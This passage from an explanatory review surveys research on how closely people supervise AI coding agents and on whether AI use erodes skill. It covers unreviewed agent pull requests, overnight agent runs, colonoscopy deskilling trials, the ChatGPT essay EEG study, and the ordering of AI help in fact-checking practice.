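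Programmers can also check an agent's work at the end, when it submits a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes to a project. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents wrote for popular software projects. Of these, 84% had no recorded review or were reviewed only by other AI agents. People may have read some of these changes without leaving a comment, so the share that no person checked is probably lower.

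When people do take part in review, they may not be judging the code independently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes research in which human involvement often consisted of steering or supervising the agent. It also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. Agents' work can therefore take more of reviewers' time when they engage with it, even though many pull requests receive no recorded human review.

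Teams seem to choose which changes to check. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects that sometimes skipped review did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their changes that reorganised existing code, and 25% of their bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. The paper also found that the overall share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell steadily over the period it covered.

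The paper suggests that projects skip review where they see less risk. This would be a sensible use of limited attention, and it counts against the idea that programmers approve everything. But leaving tests unreviewed still carries some risk, because a faulty test can let later mistakes through, including mistakes in code that people don't read because it passed its tests.

### Agents that work overnight

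Since August 2026, programmers have had fewer actions to approve. New Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans now run in *auto mode*, in which software checks each action, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. On the levels-of-automation scale, many programmers have moved from approving each action to having the computer act and inform them later.

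Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually keeps three or four sessions running in parallel and checks in when needed. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests. An engineer can't actively monitor or interrupt an agent while asleep, so the engineer's role in overnight work is limited to setting the task beforehand and reviewing the result afterwards.

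The overnight runs at Nuro suit tasks with a clear measure of success, such as a score that the agent can try to raise. Engineers go back to closer supervision when a mistake would have serious consequences. Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto checks every action by hand when an agent works on live systems. Zhou reviews each of Claude's comments on colleagues' code before it goes out. At the healthcare company Garner Health, one manager does not let auto mode approve messages to other people.

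These stories come from satisfied customers on Anthropic's website, so they probably show better habits than average. Still, they suggest that some people choose their turns deliberately, keeping for themselves the actions that would be hardest to undo. These people take fewer turns than someone who approves every command, but have more reason to pay attention to each one.

### Mathematicians formalising proofs

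In a small study of mathematics, people also differed in how involved they chose to be. *Formalising* a proof means translating it from ordinary mathematical writing into a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) began with a survey of 31 mathematics students and researchers. Of the 27 who gave a usable answer about how they wanted to work, 18 wanted to keep high-level creative or strategic control when using AI, and four never wanted to use it.

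The team then gave seven other people six problems each, with written proofs. Each participant formalised three problems without AI and three with whatever tools they liked. Access to AI raised the chance of a correct result by about 30 percentage points, with a plausible range from 10 to 50, but had no clear effect on how long the work took.

A result counted as correct only if it had both an accurate translation of the problem and a valid proof. This matters for engagement because Lean can check whether the proof is valid but not whether the formal statement means the same as the original, so someone who lets an AI do the translation still has to check it themselves.

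Collins and colleagues watched some of the screen recordings and found three ways of working. Five people did most of the formalising themselves and used AI for light autocompletion or to find useful existing results. One relied heavily on AI for many jobs but stayed closely involved, for example by using one tool to suggest intermediate results, another to fill in routine steps and a third to rewrite code in a different style. One let AI do most of the work and only occasionally edited the output. Participants regularly rejected or deleted suggestions that did not fit.

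The five who did most of the work may not have done so entirely by choice. The tools predated the widespread use of coding agents and often produced incorrect proofs, so people had to stay involved to get a good result. More capable agents let people do much less, but we can't tell from the study how many would choose to.

The person who left most of the work to AI solved only one problem. That person also had limited experience with Lean and mathematics, which could explain both the heavy reliance and the poor result. Someone who can't formalise a proof alone has more reason to hand it over and is less able to notice when the AI has translated the problem incorrectly.

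## What people can do after the AI is switched off

How active people are while working with an AI doesn't show what they can do without it. A consultant who argues with a chatbot all afternoon, or a programmer who corrects a coding agent twenty times a day, may be learning from the exchange or may be leaving to the AI the steps they need to practise. They may also keep the skill but find the work dull without the AI.

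Records of AI use can't show what people can do after the AI is switched off. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), they mostly show people applying skills they already have, and reveal much less about whether anyone is forming new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but not on the scale at which people now use AI. They have repeatedly found that AI can improve people's performance while they use it but leave their later unaided performance unchanged or worse, and that the outcome varies a good deal with how the interaction is designed.

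### Carryover

*Carryover* is the effect of a period with AI on the period without it that follows. It is positive if people learn something from the AI, and negative if they get out of practice, stop looking carefully or lose interest. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate carryover from AI's other effects. They compare the average results of people who make decisions at the same moment but have different histories with the AI:

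- *immediate effect = result with AI for the first time − result of people who have never had it*
- *habituation effect = result with AI after using it all along − result with AI for the first time*
- *global effect = result with AI after using it all along − result of people who have never had it*
- *skilling effect = result just after losing the AI − result of people who have never had it*

The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect. The skilling effect measures carryover and, despite its name, can be negative.

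In an invented example, people who have never had AI get 70% of cases right. First-time users get 80%, long-term users 75%, and long-term users who have just lost the AI 65%. The immediate effect is +10 points, habituation is −5, the global effect is +5 and the skilling effect is −5.

Carryover can distort trials in which the same people have AI for some cases and not for others, which is a common design. In the example, such a trial might show 75% with AI and 65% without, a gain of ten points. That is twice the real gain over never having AI, because earlier use has made the unaided results worse. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

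Someone who does poorly without the AI may not have lost a skill. A person who works with AI for a month misses a month of unaided practice, so they may fall behind a colleague who had that practice even if they are no worse than when they started. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) therefore recommends comparing AI users both with people who practised without it and with people who had no extra practice. Showing whether anyone got worse needs a comparable test before and after.

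### Doctors with AI on some days and not on others

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors alternated between working with AI and working alone. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after.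 The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The doctors' unassisted detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, and it remained after the team adjusted for patients' age and sex. If AI use caused the fall, frequent days of unaided work were not enough to prevent it.

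On the days with AI, the rate was 25.3%, which was 2.9 points higher than on the days without it but 3.1 points lower than before the AI was introduced. The 3.1-point difference could be due to chance. A trial that compared just the two kinds of day would show only the improvement. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that carryover may have exaggerated the benefits of AI in earlier colonoscopy trials.

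#### Objections to reading the fall as lost skill

The study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who carried on without AI, so something other than the AI may have changed between them. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation among the possible causes. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, but the team had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

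Some of the fall may also be *regression to the mean*, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 points. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The five women therefore account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean could explain the large drops at the best-performing centres.

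It is also unclear how much the fall mattered to patients. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, was almost the same before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). But advanced adenomas are rare, so the study could have missed a modest change.

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept the skill but used it less. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. A doctor used to waiting for the software's marker may search less of the image when the AI is off.

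Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable explanation in a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and focus on other parts, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend deliberate "AI-off practice", in routine work or simulation, and separate checks on performance with and without AI.

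But after AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it. If the fall was real, switching the software off now and then may not be enough. Practice might need to include feedback on what the doctor missed, which an ordinary examination rarely provides. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

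#### No clear loss after the AI had gone

A trial in Norway found no lasting change in how often doctors detected at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more during colonoscopy (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial followed 13 doctors before AI was introduced, while they had it and after it was removed, and covered 5,013 colonoscopies.

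| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement with AI. Their final rate looks higher than their initial one, but the difference almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctors had done the examinations. The AI helped them while it was on, but they seem to have learned little from it.

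Pedersen and colleagues think the schedules may explain why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the team measured their unaided work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A habit of relying on the software might fade once the software is gone for good. This would fit a lapse in attention better than a loss of skill, since people can presumably resume careful searching faster than they can relearn to recognise an adenoma.

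The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss, though. For the experienced doctors, the range of uncertainty includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final period. That group also gained more than a year of practice between the first and last periods, so normal improvement could have hidden some harm. The two studies used different software and measures of detection.

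Two other studies are more encouraging but have similar weaknesses. Pedersen and colleagues describe work by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, but doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained without it, but the study included only six doctors.

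### Essay writers who swapped conditions

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known study of what happens when people lose access to a chatbot. In the four-month study, 54 people wrote essays in three sessions. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and a third had no tools. Eighteen of the 54 then returned for a fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote without help and people who had written unaided used ChatGPT.

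The researchers recorded brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp. They looked mainly at *connectivity*, or how well the signal at one electrode statistically predicts the signal at another. In the first three sessions, connectivity was strongest in the group without tools, weaker in the search group and weakest in the ChatGPT group.

Education Week (2025) reports that 83% of the ChatGPT group could not quote from the essays they had just written, compared with 11% in each of the other groups. This mainly shows how people worked during the task. Someone who did not compose a sentence has little reason to remember its wording, but may still be able to write a good essay alone.

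The fourth session comes closer to testing carryover. When the ChatGPT users wrote unaided, their connectivity rose but did not fully reach the level of the people who had worked without tools, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpret as under-engagement. People who switched from unaided writing to ChatGPT remembered more and showed activity resembling that of the search group. This might seem to favour doing one's own work before using AI.

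#### Criticisms of the essay study

The fourth session is weak evidence for that conclusion. One group was writing with ChatGPT and the other without it, so a difference between them could come from their current tool or their history. The former ChatGPT users were also writing their first unaided essay of the study, while the group now using ChatGPT had already written three. The former ChatGPT users may have been less practised at the task without having lost any ability.

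Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comment on*, a critique of the study, that people returned to topics they had seen before, but no group wrote about a familiar topic with the same tool as before. Without that comparison, it is hard to separate the effect of changing tools from the effect of repeating a topic.

They also found that the paper by Kosmyna and colleagues contradicts itself about memory after the swap. According to its results section, people who had lost access to ChatGPT quoted their essays more accurately, but its discussion section has the reverse. The claim that starting without AI improves recall is therefore unreliable until Kosmyna and colleagues resolve the discrepancy.

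The sample was small for the number of comparisons. Stanković and colleagues estimate that the design needed about 159 participants. The study's researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes but did not clearly explain how they chose them or how they corrected for chance findings. A "significant connection" in the paper means one that was stronger in one group than in another, so counting such connections does not measure total brain activity.

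It is also unclear what weaker connectivity means. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna said that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, since it can indicate deeper engagement, inefficient thinking or overload. The website for *Your Brain on ChatGPT* calls the findings preliminary and notes that the team did not separate stages such as generating ideas and writing. The study is reasonable evidence that people who use ChatGPT for an essay work differently and remember less of the text, but weak evidence that they become worse at writing.

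### Motivation on returning to solo work

People may be able to do a task alone but no longer want to. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) describes four experiments on this, which Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. About 3,500 people did ordinary office tasks, such as writing an email, a Facebook post or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and worked alone on the second, while others did both alone.

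ChatGPT improved people's work on the first task, making performance reviews longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone. But when people moved on to a different task without it, their intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. Both stayed fairly steady among people who worked without ChatGPT throughout.

The researchers also report, in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*, that people felt less in control while they worked with ChatGPT. They regained that feeling when they returned to solo work, but their interest still fell. The researchers think the AI had removed the most demanding parts of the first task, which are often the most satisfying, and that the next task felt dull by contrast. Regaining control is therefore not enough to make someone engaged, which is a problem for any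 system that relies on handing the work back.

The team nevertheless recommends alternating between AI-assisted and independent tasks, ideally with demanding solo work early in the day and AI-assisted work later. This order makes sense given the results, because it avoids going from AI to solo work within the day. But the main comparison was between people who switched from AI to solo work and people who never used AI, so it does not show that such a schedule works. Alternating often would also create more of the switches that lowered motivation. People might get used to them, or the boredom might build up.

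Participants reported these measures themselves after a single change of task. The team suggests that repeated drops in motivation could lead to disengagement or burnout, but the experiments were too short to test this. Motivation is also only indirectly related to skill. A bored person may do a task well, though they are probably less likely to practise it by choice.

### Learning something new with AI

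The Polish doctors and the office workers already knew how to do their jobs. AI may affect people who are still learning differently, because they can give it steps they have never done themselves.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this at Anthropic in 2026 with programmers who had to use an unfamiliar *library*, a collection of ready-made code. According to Trattner's summary, those randomly assigned AI access showed less mastery of the library in a later assessment. How much they learned also seemed to depend on how they used the AI. But the programmers chose how to work, so better learners may have used the AI differently, as may have happened with the consultants who did their own analysis.

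Experiments that controlled the form of help provide stronger evidence that it matters. Trattner describes one by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. Students with an unrestricted chatbot did better during practice but worse on later unaided work than students who never had AI. A version designed to guide students through problems largely avoided this harm. Buçinca and colleagues tested an AI that gave advice on choosing exercises. People made better decisions on their own afterwards when the AI had contrasted its answer with the one they were likely to have in mind than when it had justified only its own.

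AI help doesn't always reduce later performance. Karny and colleagues found that AI assistance helped people make a series of decisions while it was available and had no detectable effect after it was removed. By contrast, Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months and estimated that adopting AI raised homework scores but lowered closed-book exam scores. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the estimate holds only if adopters' scores would otherwise have followed the same trend as other students' scores.

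In experiments on mathematics and reading, Grace Liu and colleagues found that people gave up sooner and did worse when working alone right after a short period of AI help. This may be related to the boredom that Suqing Wu and colleagues measured, but neither study shows how long the effect lasts.

### Checking health claims eight days later

Of the studies covered here, one on fact-checking most directly tests whether the order of turns affects later skill. Trattner reports selected results from this study, in which researchers randomly assigned 552 US adults to one of three kinds of practice. Everyone judged ten health claims.

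- **Answer-first AI:** People saw the AI's verdict and explanation before giving their own judgement.
- **Evidence-first AI:** People saw evidence and had to make an initial judgement before the AI revealed its verdict.
- **Source practice:** People checked the claims using sources, without AI.

The evidence-first version is a human-first workflow, like having doctors diagnose before they see the AI's opinion. If committing to an answer makes people think harder, it should leave them better at judging claims on their own. To test this, the researchers invited everyone back. After a median of eight days, 474 people returned and judged 16 new claims with evidence cards but no AI.

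#### What the odds ratio means

The result for the two AI groups is an *odds ratio*, which compares how likely an outcome is in two groups. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

*odds = p / (1 − p)*

*odds ratio = odds in the evidence-first group / odds in the answer-first group*

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio above 1 would favour the evidence-first group. The study's estimate was 0.791, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.624 to 1.002.

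An odds ratio of 0.791 compares the odds of being right, so it does not mean that people were right 79.1% as often. If the answer-first group had been right on 70% of claims, its odds would be 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33. Multiplying by 0.791 gives odds of 1.85 for the evidence-first group, which means it would be right about 65% of the time. The ends of the interval correspond to about 59% and 70%.

The study found no detectable advantage for the evidence-first version. The estimate suggests a disadvantage, though the interval just includes 1. This isn't enough to conclude that evidence-first practice is harmful, but a substantial benefit looks unlikely for this design. A separate test of whether the groups were within five percentage points of each other was inconclusive, so they can't be called equivalent either.

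#### A good score with the AI and a poor one without it

At the end of the practice session, people judged eight more claims, the first four with AI and the last four without.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-first | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| Evidence-first | 92.1% | 64.3% |

The evidence-first group scored higher with the AI but lower without it, so anyone who tested only the joint work would have preferred the wrong design for building independent skill. This evidence is suggestive at best because, as Trattner warns, the unaided claims always came last, so the study can't separate the effect of losing the AI from any effects of tiredness, practice or carryover.

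The two versions also differed in ways besides order, such as the chances people had to revise their answers and the feedback they received. The AI's verdicts were always correct, so nobody had to catch an AI mistake. Committing to an answer before learning that the AI disagrees might help people more when the AI is sometimes wrong, because they have to work out who is right.

Trattner's published figures show only that making a judgement first had no clear advantage over seeing the answer first. They can't show whether people learned from the AI or lost ability, because Trattner does not report how the AI groups compared with the people who practised with sources, and the study had no group without practice. Trattner leaves the full results to a separate paper.

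### Schedules that researchers have tested

The studies covered quite different patterns of AI use, and most of them included only one switch from working with AI to working alone.

| | Pattern of AI use | Compared with | Time of the unaided work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy in Poland | On some days and off on others | The same doctors before AI | Between days with AI |
| Colonoscopy in Norway | One long period | The same doctors before AI | After the AI had gone |
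| Essays | Three sessions with ChatGPT, then one without | People who swapped the other way | The fourth session |
| Office tasks | One task with ChatGPT, then one without | People who did both alone | Straight afterwards |
| Health claims | One practice session, with the AI's answer before or after the person's | The other order, and practice with sources | About eight days later |

The Polish doctors had the schedule closest to regular turns. The study had no comparison group that used AI every day, so it cannot rule out that the days without AI protected the doctors from a larger fall. Trattner mentions one other study with repeated switches, in which Rani and colleagues had people discuss news with an AI over four weeks and tested their unaided judgement in each session. Their accuracy before each discussion did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new items just after each discussion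 declined from week to week. That study had no comparison group without AI.

None of these studies compared frequent alternation with the same amount of AI use in a single block, or varied the share of unaided work to find out whether, for example, one day a week is enough to maintain a skill. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend AI-off practice, but researchers have yet to test how often it should happen or what it should include. The experiments on human-first diagnosis tested doctors during joint work but did not test them working alone afterward. Even the 1996 flight-simulator experiment, in which a short manual period improved people's monitoring of the automation, did not measure how well they could do the task by hand.

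Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that would randomly assign some people to have AI throughout, others never to have it, and the rest to start or stop using it at different times. Comparing people who had just stopped with those who had never started would separate the aftereffects of AI use from seasonal changes and ordinary improvement, which the colonoscopy studies could not do. But each person would change condition at most once, so testing turn-taking would require another group that alternates.

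Such a trial would have to last long enough for skills to fade, and test the skills most likely to do so. Trattner cites research by Casner and colleagues, who found that airline pilots' rarely practised skills had deteriorated in automated cockpits. The decline was clearest in mental skills such as navigation and recalling procedures, which pilots can neglect even if they regularly take the controls.
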